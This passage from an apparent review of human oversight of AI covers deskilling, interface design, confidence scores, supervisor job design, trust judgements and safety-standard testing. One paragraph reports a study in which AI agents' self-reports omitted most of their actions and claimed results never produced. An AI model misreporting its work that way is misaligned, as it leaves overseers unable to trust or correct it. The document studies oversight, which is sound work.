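|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using the software, but the more experienced doctors did not. After the software was removed, neither group was significantly better or worse than before it was introduced. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in that group.

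Pedersen and colleagues think their result may differ from the Polish one because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The size of the growths may also matter, since the Norwegian measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm and the Polish one includes small adenomas. A decline limited to small growths would be consistent with both studies. Even if the decline ends when doctors stop using the software, it would still matter to a hospital that plans to keep using it.

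For oversight, it matters more whether experts notice what the software misses while they are using it. In a small study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71% without its help and 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a clinic. But the same readers worked both with and without the AI, so using it can impair an expert's checking even if the expert has lost no skill.

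### Choosing an expert, a specialist or a team

An organisation can assign oversight to a domain expert, to someone trained specifically in oversight, or to a team that includes both. No study described here compares the three directly, so the evidence for each is indirect.

Domain experts can compare an output with other evidence and often have the standing to reject it. The mammography results suggest that long experience helps when the system is wrong. But experts are expensive, and in fields such as hiring and lending they may have their own prejudices. They may also add little when the system is better than they are. In a trial of 50 physicians that Sánchez reviews, those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on complex cases, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The physicians with access evidently left much of the model's ability unused, and today's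 models are considerably stronger.

Experts who see one case at a time can also miss a system that is failing overall, which is the best argument for an oversight specialist. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor at the bedside could not easily have worked this out from individual alerts, but a specialist with access to the hospital's records could have compared the alerts with the final diagnoses, even without being able to diagnose sepsis.

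Specialists could also take their system knowledge and supervisory practice from one sector to another, but they are much less suited to judging individual outputs. The novices in Ma and colleagues' study were capable professionals, yet seven of the nine who built a model missed its central flaw. But they had no special training in oversight, so a trained specialist might have done better. This gap in the evidence is important, especially for fields such as recruitment, where there may be no licensed expert to appoint instead.

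A team could combine these strengths if its members notice different things. When the same 20 professionals reviewed flawed work without AI, designers questioned the purpose and looked at the visuals, product managers asked about the audience, and data scientists and software engineers looked first at the method. But nobody noticed that one written conclusion did not match the numbers it was supposed to explain, so a mixed team would not have caught that error.

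Adding a second supervisor can catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Suppose two supervisors judge outputs independently, either can block one, and each has the EduPanel experts' hit rate of 44% and false alarm rate of 10%. Together they would catch 69% of the errors but also object to 19% of the correct outputs. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the second supervisor raises errors caught from 22 to 34 and false alarms from 95 to about 180. Each supervisor may also leave a problem to the other, as the overseers in the hiring example could.

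Dividing the work may therefore make more sense than having both people check every output. In a hospital, radiologists could check individual scans while a specialist tracks error rates, plants test cases and has the authority to suspend the software. A fair trial would compare this arrangement with spending the same money on more radiologists, because a team might do better just by having more people.

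## How the interface and the design of the job affect oversight

Radiologists and a specialist who split oversight at a hospital need different screens. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar split in hiring, where the hiring manager's tool warns of poor sound or likely transcription errors for an individual applicant, while the technician's dashboard shows benchmarks for the whole system.

### What an interface has to do

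An interface has to make signs of error available, noticeable and interpretable and let the supervisor intervene quickly, and it can fail at any one of these separately.

Reviewers often cannot see signs of error when AI agents report on their own work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that such reports mention only about 9% of the actions the agents took. Most of the unsupported claims in the reports were results that an agent reported without taking the action needed to produce them, and no one could detect these from the report alone.

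Operators can also miss a warning sign that is on the screen. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) describes an invented but plausible case in which a submarine technician watches one security display for a network of nearly a thousand nodes. Evidence of an intruder appears in the same list as a notice about outdated printer firmware. The technician eventually treats the whole list as background noise.

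At Three Mile Island, the operators misread a light on the control panel. It showed only that the relief valve had received the signal to close, but they took it to mean that the valve had closed, when it was jammed open.

Even a supervisor who understands the problem may respond too slowly. In *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) cite a 1999 study in which about half the drivers supervising an automated car were too complacent to respond properly in an emergency. In another experiment they cite, people responded more slowly just after automation failed than when they had been working by hand, although the delay was shorter if the automation had been only partial. The person first has to work out what is going on, so a bigger stop button would not help much. For critical infrastructure, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based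 Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) recommends letting operators fall back to lower levels of automation, with fine-grained manual control, when a fault occurs.

Supervisors cannot reliably report whether an interface works. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent on six tasks, some with obvious defects and others with silent ones. Participants were often confident even when they had missed a silent defect.

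### Explanations

An explanation of a system's output can help a supervisor only if the supervisor reads it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, but found that they did not.

A fluent explanation can also do harm. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 innovations without AI, with unexplained AI advice, or with AI advice and a written explanation. The written explanations may have led evaluators to reject more of the promising but unconventional ideas, possibly because an unusual idea's weaknesses are easier to put into words than its potential.

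Explanations are probably more useful when people can check them against a source. A reviewer can check a debt balance against a bank statement in seconds, but no document can confirm a prediction that a job applicant will perform well. If a debtor does not respond to a lawsuit, a court can rule for the creditor by default, but someone should check that the creditor's documents support the claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cites the relevant documents. People who used it made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address than people working alone, and they were 24% to 34% faster. The study did not test the citations separately from the assistant's conclusions, so some of this gain may have come from people copying correct answers.

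An experiment on explanations therefore needs to include both right and wrong advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compares several kinds of AI support on visual puzzles, with six correct and four incorrect AI answers. It measures how often people accept the correct answers and replace the incorrect ones with the right solution. Its subtitle, "Different Strategies for Different Tasks", is a warning against requiring one kind of explanation everywhere.

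### Confidence scores

A confidence score is the system's estimate of how likely its output is to be right. It should help people decide which outputs to check, provided the scores are accurate (for example, about 90% of the outputs marked 90% are right). But people often use even accurate scores badly.

In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also put less effort into checking when the AI's confidence score was high, which makes its confident mistakes especially dangerous.

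In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. On average, the predictions did not improve their performance, while information about the patient's background did. The radiologists also treated the AI's view and their own as independent evidence, although both came partly from the same image. Suppose a radiologist and the software each put the chance of disease at 75%, starting from even odds. If their evidence is independent, the combined chance is 90%, but if both estimates are based on the same shadow, it is still 75%.

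People can make better decisions when an automated system shows them less detail. In a randomised experiment with loan specialists, Hoong replaced a continuous risk score with a coarser signal, as a bank might do by showing "high risk" instead of "63%". The specialists made better decisions with the coarse signal than with either the full score or no AI. The best threshold between high and low risk depends on the decision and on what the specialists already know, so a threshold that works for loans won't necessarily work in radiology.

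### Alerts

How much an alert helps depends on the task as well as the alert's design. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared visual alerts, touch alerts and both together by having participants rate their own situation awareness. For ground vehicles, the average rating was 21.3 with visual alerts and 23.7 with touch alerts. For aircraft, the averages were 16.0 and 21.5, a gap more than twice as large. Adding visual alerts to touch alerts did not raise the average for either vehicle type. These ratings measure how aware participants felt, which may differ from how many hazards they would catch.

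Alerts can be effective without being conspicuous. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) tracked the gaze of people supervising simulated drones and used subtle cues to guide their attention. Performance improved, although 88% of participants said they had not noticed the cues. More obvious cues have annoyed people in some other studies, and annoyed people may switch alerts off.

Cars also alert drivers who stop paying attention. Cabrall and colleagues reviewed partly automated cars on sale around 2017 and found that Tesla's system had the most stages of warning. It began beeping 15 seconds after the first message to hold the wheel, and started gradually slowing the car at about 30 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car covers more than 900 metres in 30 seconds. This sequence can deal with a sleeping driver but is far too slow to help one who has missed an obstacle.

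### Asking for the person's judgement first

Some interfaces withhold the AI's advice until the person has decided, a design psychologists call *cognitive forcing* because it makes people think before they can agree. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that forcing people to decide first reduced their overreliance on AI. However, people preferred and trusted designs that did not force them to decide first. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* adds that the people who benefited most were already inclined to think hard, so supervisors who most need the design may benefit least from it.

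A confirmation button is a much weaker safeguard. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an AI system for literature reviews with mandatory checkpoints. After a short session, 22 of 63 users still reported high trust in its summaries without further checking. The system also got good usability ratings, so such ratings are evidently a poor guide to how carefully people check.

Deciding first doesn't fully protect people from bad advice either, as the heart-sound experiment showed. *Beyond AI advice* tests a stricter design, in which a person and the AI judge a case separately and a second person decides if the two disagree. This design was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

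The benefit of a tie-breaker depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose two people are each right 80% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and all their errors are independent. If the second person decides whenever the first person and the AI disagree, the final decision will be right about 91% of the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the final decision will be right about 94% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone, and the second person will still be needed in 23 cases out of 100.

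### Summaries in place of raw data

Nobody can read everything an AI agent does in a day, so interfaces increasingly summarise it. But summaries can influence people who think they are ignoring them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants ranked AI summaries below user reviews and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet summaries that participants rated unhelpful often influenced them anyway. More warnings about AI would not necessarily help, since the participants were already sceptical.

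*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work. Participants missed small errors with important consequences when they were shown a long list of steps interspersed with summaries. Other designs that focused on the steps gave useful context but could make people feel justified in relying too much on the agent. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident with it, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

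A company can reduce the risk by generating summaries from the agent's activity log instead of the agent's account, and linking each claim to the action behind it. Supervisors could then check a sample of the claims. They would still need a way to see actions the summary leaves out, such as deleting a database, because the links lead only to actions it mentions.

### Ecological interface design

Results for these devices vary because the work varies. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of people and AI working together in many domains, finds that results depend on factors such as how structured the task is and how the AI's output fits into the workflow. Around 1990, Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente turned a similar idea into a design method called *ecological interface design*. Designers first analyse the work's purpose, the laws or rules that limit what is possible, the functions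 that achieve the purpose, and the equipment. They then build a display that shows the current situation against those limits.

Designers can write alarms only for faults they have anticipated, but a display of limits can reveal unexpected ones. For example, if more water enters a tank than leaves it and the level does not rise, there must be a leak or a faulty sensor.

Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, is a simple example. Cabrall and colleagues cite work by Seppelt and Lee in 2007, which found benefits from continuously displaying how the car was moving relative to other vehicles. The display included the time gap to the car ahead and the time to collision. Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h, 45 metres behind another car:

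- The time gap is 45 metres ÷ 30 metres per second = 1.5 seconds.
- If the car ahead slows to 72 km/h, the gap closes at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 4.5 seconds.
- To avoid a crash, the following car must brake at 10² ÷ (2 × 45), or about 1.1 metres per second squared.

A cruise control that can brake at up to 3 metres per second squared can handle situations that need no more braking than that. If the car needs to brake at 10 metres per second squared to avoid a stationary obstacle 45 metres ahead, the driver has to act at once. A light that says "cruise control on" looks the same in both situations, so it doesn't show the driver when to take over.

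The same method would produce different displays for the insulin pump and the aid-granting system. The last two columns are illustrations, not tested designs.

| | Cruise control | Insulin pump | Aid-granting system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep moving without a collision | Keep blood sugar in a safe range | Pay every eligible family on time |
| Limits | Distance, speed and braking power | How fast insulin and food act | Eligibility rules and payment deadlines |
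| What the display shows | Time gap and time to collision | Predicted blood sugar, with insulin still active | Each rule beside the family's documents, and days left to pay |

A universal interface standard could therefore require the analysis and a test with real users, but it should not prescribe the screen design. It could also require intervention functions such as override and a safe state, while each sector decides where the controls go and how fast they must work. Requiring every high-risk system to show a confidence score would be easier to audit, but the lending and fact-checking results suggest it could make some decisions worse.

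The method works best when physical laws set the limits. No physical law determines who will repay a loan, so an analyst has to choose which facts to show. If the analyst chooses badly, even a clear display may be misleading.

### When experts redo the AI's work

People bring habits from their old job to the new one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four co-design workshops with 12 people who had experience grading in psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

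Most participants initially graded the answers themselves and compared their marks with the AI's, which they later judged inefficient and frustrating. One participant said the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits. When the groups designed their own interfaces, some left out the "accept" button for individual tests because it prompted people to decide on every one. All the groups added ways to sort or group the answers, for instance to find students just below the pass mark.

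Redoing the work can be useful because it gives the supervisor the independent judgement that cognitive forcing is meant to protect. Participants in the workshops ran into trouble because they tried to redo the grading for all 82 answers. It might be better to grade a small random sample without seeing the AI's marks, then use the results to decide where to look more closely.

The participants' feelings could also bias their checking. One participant who looked for undeserved points felt bad about taking them away, while another enjoyed saving students from failing unfairly. Supervisors who follow these feelings will correct errors that are too harsh and leave those that are too generous. An interface that highlights only borderline fails would encourage this bias, even though it makes the work feel more meaningful.

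The workshops produced twelve considerations for designers, many of which involve trade-offs. For example, an AI with a human-like character may make the job less lonely but also lead people to trust it too much. The workshops did not measure whether any of the proposed interfaces helped people find errors.

### Three months with a learning assistant

In their three-month study of the eight tutors who reviewed a learning assistant's conversations with students, Faas and colleagues used five characteristics of good oversight work, which come from research on job design:

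- *Stimulating*: the work is varied and meaningful.
- *Mastery*: supervisors understand the AI and their role, and learn how well they are doing.
- *Autonomous*: they have some choice over how and when to work.
- *Relational*: they have contact with colleagues and the people affected.
- *Tolerable*: the workload is manageable and the duties do not conflict.

The tutors were mostly happy with their autonomy and workload. But they found the reviews repetitive, felt cut off from the students, and didn't know whether their feedback changed anything. In week 9, the researchers made six changes.

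| Change | What it did | How it went |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations by criteria such as length | Tutors valued the control, and the work became more stimulating |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post conversations for colleagues to discuss | It created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Tutors wanted more frequent comments |
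| Save for later | Stored a conversation for another time | Tutors had little need for it, though one used it to prompt discussions |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student without knowing who it was | It made intervention more direct, but students could not reply |
| Change in the AI's behaviour | Revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' feedback | Tutors wanted continuing changes |

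Ratings of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. Yet all but one rated the task as equally or less relational than before, perhaps because talking to colleagues made them notice how little contact they had with students.

The tutors had good reason to keep doubting their impact. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before letting it affect students, so the researchers used it to change the assistant only once. A progress display could have shown the tutors how many comments they had written, but it could not have shown steady improvement in an assistant that had barely changed. Faas and colleagues treat this as a fault in the oversight arrangement rather than the interface.

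A study of eight tutors on one university course can identify problems, but it can't show how common they are. The tutors had only about three weeks with the new features, which all arrived together near the end of a busy term, and the study had no comparison group. It measured how the tutors experienced the work rather than whether they caught more of the assistant's mistakes.

### Six ways to keep supervisors engaged

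Boredom is a much older problem in vehicles and control rooms, where people become worse at noticing signals after watching for a long time, an effect called vigilance decrement. Cabrall and colleagues sorted the proposed remedies into six areas.

| Solution area | Example | Finding or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervising role | Skip cars that steer themselves but need constant watching | The car must be able to manage alone |
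| Reduce it objectively | Return control to the person from time to time | Monitoring improved afterwards, but very short cycles increased workload |
| Change how it feels | Let the driver and the car steer together | Safety improved in a simulator |
| Train, select or reward people | Give points for cooperative driving | Drivers cooperated more in a simulator |
| Support their thinking | Show the automation's status clearly | Drivers of partly automated cars wanted this information |
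| Use the surroundings | Relate the car's state to nearby traffic | The cruise-control display had benefits |

They then classified 34 publications from several domains. Supporting people's thinking, reducing the role and using the surroundings came up about equally often, while very few publications recommended avoiding the role. That may be partly because the search terms covered keeping attention or engagement "in supervisory control", and someone who thinks people should not do this job is less likely to write about keeping them attentive.

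Publications on drones mostly favoured reducing the supervising role, while those on ground robots favoured training or selection. But there were few publications in each domain, and all three raters agreed on the main category for only six of the 34. The survey also counts recommendations, so it does not show whether the popular solutions are effective.

### What design can and cannot fix

Protecting the person's own judgement from the system's advice is the principle with the best support across domains. *Beyond AI advice* found gains from this in several data sets, although the tie-breaker calculation shows that the benefit can disappear when the AI is very accurate. The work on court files and cruise control also supports showing people evidence they can check. Directing attention to selected cases improved results in the drone simulation, and the graders and tutors asked for something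 similar. However, supervisors who rely on any such filter also need to see a random sample of cases, or they will never see the errors that the filter leaves out.

A better interface cannot solve some problems. It cannot give the benefits official more than a minute and a half per decision, remove the hiring manager's incentive to fill a post quickly, or enable a driver to respond in time when a collision is half a second away.

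Interface design also cannot settle what counts as a good output. One tutor noticed that they had criticised the assistant for something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. The tutors asked for a common goal, and the software could have displayed one or shown where they disagreed. But Faas and colleagues argue that the teaching team, the deployer or the provider has to choose the standard and take responsibility for it. Otherwise, whichever tutor opens a conversation chooses the standard for it.

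## How trustworthiness is judged across domains

Each tutor also had to form some view of how reliable the learning assistant was, if only to decide how closely to read its answers. Whoever approved the assistant for the course had to do the same before any student used it. Most automated systems are judged by both supervisors and *assessors*, such as test engineers, auditors and regulators. Supervisors judge a system while working with it, based on what they see. Assessors judge it before it goes into use and at intervals afterwards. Supervisors in very different fields probably reason in similar ways, but assessors use such different methods that their results are hard to compare.

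### What a supervisor goes by

People can't observe a system's trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from *cues*, such as an accuracy figure in the manual, a strange output, a colleague's remark or the maker's logo. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in its Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which is adapted from research on how people judge each other, for instance when they conclude that a talkative stranger in colourful clothes is an extravert.

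The inference can go wrong in four ways:

- *The cue is irrelevant.* A human-like voice can make people trust a system more, but a designer can give any system such a voice, however bad it is.
- *The cue is missing.* The quality of the training data may matter a great deal, but users often have no access to it.
- *The person doesn't notice the cue.* The information may sit behind an inconspicuous link, or the person may be in a hurry.
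- *The person misreads the cue.* Lay people tend to give more weight to a few experiences of their own than to large-scale tests, and early errors count for more than later ones.

This model builds on the psychologist David Funder's model of personality judgement, in which the four corresponding factors multiply. If each were at 80% of its ideal value, the judgement would be only 41% as accurate as it could be, and if any were at zero, the others would not help. No scale measures the factors this precisely, but because they multiply, improving only one may achieve little.

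People can use the model as a checklist in any sector, but the remedies will differ. A radiologist who checks a bleed detector always has a relevant cue, the scan itself, so training in reading scans and flags should help. A loan officer rarely learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and training cannot supply that missing cue.

Trustworthiness in this model also depends on who is judging the system. Schlicker and colleagues compare it to filling in a list of requirements that differs from person to person. A novice who wants a diagnostic system to do better than they would might be satisfied with 85% accuracy, while an expert with the same requirement might need 95%. In another example, two people, one with light skin and one with dark skin, both want software that classifies a melanoma correctly 90% of the time. The software manages 95% on light skin and 80% on dark skin,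 so it meets the requirement for the first person but not the second, and both can be right in judging it differently. A single trustworthiness rating for all users could not reflect these differences.

A supervisor has to judge single outputs as well as the whole system. Even if the manual gives an error rate of 5%, the supervisor still has to work out whether a particular output is wrong. How much they need to know depends on what the oversight is for. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways in which oversight can reduce harm: taking over when the system fails or reaches its limits, catching its errors, and combining human and machine judgement to outperform either alone. A rough idea of the system's limits can be enough for taking over, but to outperform the system, the supervisor has to know in each case whether it is more likely to be right than they are.

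### Judgements that people pass on

Few supervisors test a system themselves. They mostly rely on what Schlicker and colleagues call *secondary cues*, which come from other people's assessments, such as a certificate, a manual, a manager's enthusiasm, or a colleague's complaint. These cues save a lot of time, but they reflect the standards of whoever produced them. Suppose Alice certifies a benefits system as fair because it treats everyone identically, and Bob buys it believing that "fair" means giving more to those who have contributed more. Both can read the certificate correctly and still disagree about whether the system deserves it.

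Secondary cues can also be incomplete or false. A developer may publish a system's overall accuracy but not how many of its alarms were correct, so a certifier who relies on those figures never sees the weakness. Schlicker and colleagues cite Volkswagen's fraudulent emissions data as an example of deception.

Their paper is conceptual and does not test the model. Other researchers have started to apply it in particular fields. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) uses it to study software that manages investments, and its subtitle suggests that formal verification may have no effect on how much people say they trust the software but a large one on how they invest. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a 1994 experiment that also found a difference between stated trust and behaviour. Information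 about an expert system made people's confidence in its reliability more accurate but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. The review also found that researchers have no single definition of appropriate trust, so two studies from different sectors may both report that trust was "appropriate" after measuring different things.

### Trust after an expert's mistake in two domains

Direct comparisons between domains are rare. In September 2026, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues published a comparison of how people judge an expert who works with AI. They showed 166 online participants a video of a technician scanning a patient's leg for a blood clot and asked them to imagine being the patient. The technician made either two errors or none. In one version the technician checked the scan against a reference book, in another the technician asked an AI system to check it, and in the third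 the AI monitored the scan throughout. Every scan ended successfully, and the AI was never wrong. The researchers combined the results with data from 157 people in an earlier study of academic advising that had the same structure.

In both domains, experts who made mistakes got lower ratings on all eight measures, including expertise, integrity and willingness to use the expert again, even though every mistake had been corrected. The researchers found no sign that the size of this drop differed between the domains. Participants' trust in the AI did not change significantly with the expert's performance.

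The effect of how the AI entered the work did not carry over.

| Average rating of the expert's expertise (1 to 7) | Academic advising | Leg scan |
|---|---|---|
| Expert works without AI | 5.87 | 4.61 |
| Expert asks the AI for a check | 5.67 | 4.99 |
| AI checks automatically | 5.73 | 5.71 |

The three arrangements made no detectable difference in advising. In the leg scan, automatic checking raised the technician's rating by more than a point compared with working alone. Yet the technician was equally skilled in all three versions, so the arrangement was an irrelevant cue in Schlicker and colleagues' sense. A few participants said that asking for help suggested inexperience, while automatic checks looked like routine quality control. Kim and colleagues suggest that designers could make the checking look more routine to patients, which might well raise the ratings but would not help patients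 tell a good technician from a bad one.

Advising participants used an interactive interface while medical participants watched a video, so the format could explain some of the difference between domains. A non-significant difference in the error penalty also doesn't prove that the penalty was the same. Most importantly for oversight, the participants were lay people judging a human expert, and none supervised an AI system or saw the AI make a mistake. The study supports the idea that people give lower ratings to whoever they see making an error, whatever the domain. It is much weaker evidence about whether supervisors in a bank and a hospital would react the same way to a faulty AI.

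### How one general standard became many

Assessors mostly use the methods of their own sector, even though they have more time and data than supervisors. Regulators approve aircraft, drugs and bank models under separate laws, and each sector has its own accident records or outcome data. The sectors also count failures differently, because a braking system runs continuously while a diagnosis is a single event.

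The history of IEC 61508, an international standard first published in the late 1990s, is probably the best evidence on how widely a general method can be applied. The standard covers *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, and its drafters meant it to apply to any industry. Engineers identify a hazard, estimate how often it would cause harm without protection, and decide how much risk is tolerable. The gap between the unprotected risk and the tolerable risk determines which of four *safety integrity levels* the system must meet. For a system that works continuously, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour), and the highest requires fewer than one per 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour).

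Industries kept this logic but wrote their own versions.

| Standard | Sector | Main local change |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511 | Chemical and other process plants | Deals mainly with safety systems that stand by until needed, so the usual measure is the chance of failing when needed |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Has its own levels, A to D, which depend partly on whether the driver could avoid the harm |
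| IEC 62061 | Machinery | Leaves out the highest level |
| EN 50129 | Railway signalling | Requires a safety case before the equipment goes into service |

Two of these versions make the required level depend on the human supervisor. Suppose a tank in a chemical plant would burst once in ten years without protection, and the company will tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. The safety system can fail at most once in 500 times it is needed, which requires level 2. But plant engineers commonly assume that an operator with a clear alarm and enough time will respond correctly nine times out of ten. If they count on that operator, the safety system can fail up to once in 50 times, and level 1 is enough.

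Cars have a similar rule. If a fault could make a car brake hard by itself at motorway speed, and fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid harm, the function needs level D. Level C is enough if at least 90% could avoid harm, and level B if at least 99% could. The usual target for random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour at level D and below 10⁻⁷ at levels B and C. An optimistic assumption about drivers can make the hardware target ten times looser. This seems a good reason to measure how well supervisors detect and handle errors before relying on them in the calculation.

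### Failures per hour, errors per case and losses per year

A failure rate per hour counts faults in the equipment but not wrong answers from equipment that is working as designed. If a car's camera mistakes a white lorry for the sky, for example, no part has broken. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for such problems. In medicine, wrong answers from working software are the main concern, so assessors measure accuracy per case, as in the FDA's files on bleed detectors.

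Under US regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk, which shaped practice well beyond the United States, banks were expected to review a model's reasoning, monitor it continually and compare its predictions with outcomes, while people independent of the developers challenged the results. Some checks have a clear pass mark. Under a long-standing international rule, a bank estimates a daily trading loss that it should exceed on only one day in 100, then counts how often it does so in 250 trading days. The expected number is 2.5. Up to four is acceptable, five to nine raises questions, and at ten or more the regulator presumes the model is faulty.

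None of the assessments contain the facts needed to convert such figures into comparable measures of harm. All the numbers in this example are invented, including the lending model's error rate, which a real bank would struggle to measure.

| | Car control system | Bleed detector | Lending model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor's figure | 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour | Misses 10% of bleeds | Wrongly refuses 2% of applicants |
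| Exposure | Half an hour per trip | 5% of scans show bleeding | One decision per application |
| Failures per million uses | 0.005 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Share the supervisor fails to correct | 10% | 15% | 70% |
| Share of those that cause serious harm | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Serious harms per million uses | 0.00025 | 150 | 700 |

Only the first row comes from the assessor, and the others depend on where and how people use the system. If the same detector were used in a department where 40% of scans show bleeding, the number of patients seriously harmed would rise from 150 to 1,200 per million scans, even though the detector's accuracy would not change.

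The last row is still not a fair comparison. A serious injury in a crash, a stroke patient treated too late and a family that loses a house are different harms, and someone has to decide how to weigh them. The comparison also depends on what would have happened without the system. A radiologist who missed 15% of bleeds would miss 7,500 in a million scans when working alone, but 750 with the detector, if their errors are independent and the radiologist confirms every correct flag. The detector therefore prevents far more harm than it fails to prevent, while a fault in the car's controls creates a new danger.

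### A limit on what testing can show

In every sector, if a system has gone through *n* independent trials without failing, then with 95% confidence its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because a system with failure rate *p* has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of getting through *n* trials without failing. If *p* is 3/*n*, this probability is close to e⁻³, or about 5%, and it is lower still for higher failure rates.

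Under this rule, modest targets are feasible to test. If a bleed detector found all 300 bleeds in a test, its miss rate would be below about 1%. If 5% of scans show a bleed, a hospital would need about 6,000 scans to find that many, which is a lot of work but possible.

It is almost impossible to show from operating experience alone that a system meets the targets in functional safety. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour takes 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for one machine. Ten thousand machines running day and night would need almost three and a half years, and a single failure would raise the total to about 474 million hours. A significant software update could also make much of the earlier record irrelevant. Airliners have an even stricter target for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which would take three billion hours without such a failure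 to show. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND did a similar calculation for self-driving cars. They found that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause deaths no more often than human drivers in the United States.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Three hundred million quiet hours on dry roads would show very little about snow.

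This is why sectors with very low target failure rates also rely on evidence about process. IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, but for software it lists development and checking techniques, which become stricter at higher safety levels. Aviation regulators similarly want evidence that each requirement for an airliner's software leads to particular lines of code and that tests have exercised the code thoroughly. An assessor who has good reason to expect a reliable system needs fewer hours of testing to be convinced. However, nobody has a dependable way to convert evidence of a careful process into a failure rate such as 10⁻⁸, so assessors rely largely on professional judgement.

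Machine learning weakens evidence from the development process, because a trained model has no lines of code that correspond to its requirements. Developers can follow every step carefully and still not know what the model has learned. For the most critical functions, an assessor may therefore be unable to rely on either tests or process. It is often safest to keep the model out of these functions or to constrain it with a simpler system that engineers can verify. EASA restricts learned components in aircraft for much the same reasons.

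### Testing on a defined population of uses

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argue in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that statistical testing should be the core of assessment in every sector. Nobody can predict the result of training, so a model may work on several similar inputs and fail on another that lies among them. They compare such a model to a knife that can cut broccoli and ripe watermelons but unexpectedly fails on a certain kind of apple. The buyer should ask how likely the knife is to fail in a private kitchen in Europe, and the answer may differ for a restaurant or a kitchen in China.

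Their method has three parts:

1. Define the application domain precisely enough that someone could collect random cases from it, one at a time.
2. Set minimum performance requirements, based on an analysis of the risks.
3. Test the system on random cases that had no influence on its development.

The third part is the same everywhere, and a statistician could do it without knowing much about the sector. However, certifiers cannot take the common shortcut of reusing one fixed set of test cases, because information about those cases will eventually get into training.

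Everything else depends on domain knowledge. For a bleed detector, the definition has to cover the types of scanner, the thickness of the image slices, and whether patients who have just had brain surgery are included. Nessler and colleagues want the definition to be clear enough that independent people who know the field would understand it the same way. Setting the minimum requirements takes even more local judgement, because it means deciding how much harm is acceptable.

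Testing a system on a random sample of cases suits stable, frequent tasks with a known right answer, such as reading scans, far better than it suits lending or fraud detection. A bank can collect random applications, but it has no repayment records for the people it turned down. Criminals change their methods once they know what a fraud detector catches, so last year's random sample does not represent next year's cases.

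Nessler and colleagues criticised a draft of the AI Act for demanding extensive documentation without setting testable quality requirements. The final Act requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, but it lets providers choose the thresholds. One of the authors works for TÜV Austria, a certification company that could profit from compulsory testing. The argument is sound regardless of that interest, but the paper is less convincing when it ranks human oversight below model quality. In the example above, halving the share of missed bleeds that the radiologist fails to correct would help patients as much as halving the detector's miss rate.

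### Assurance cases

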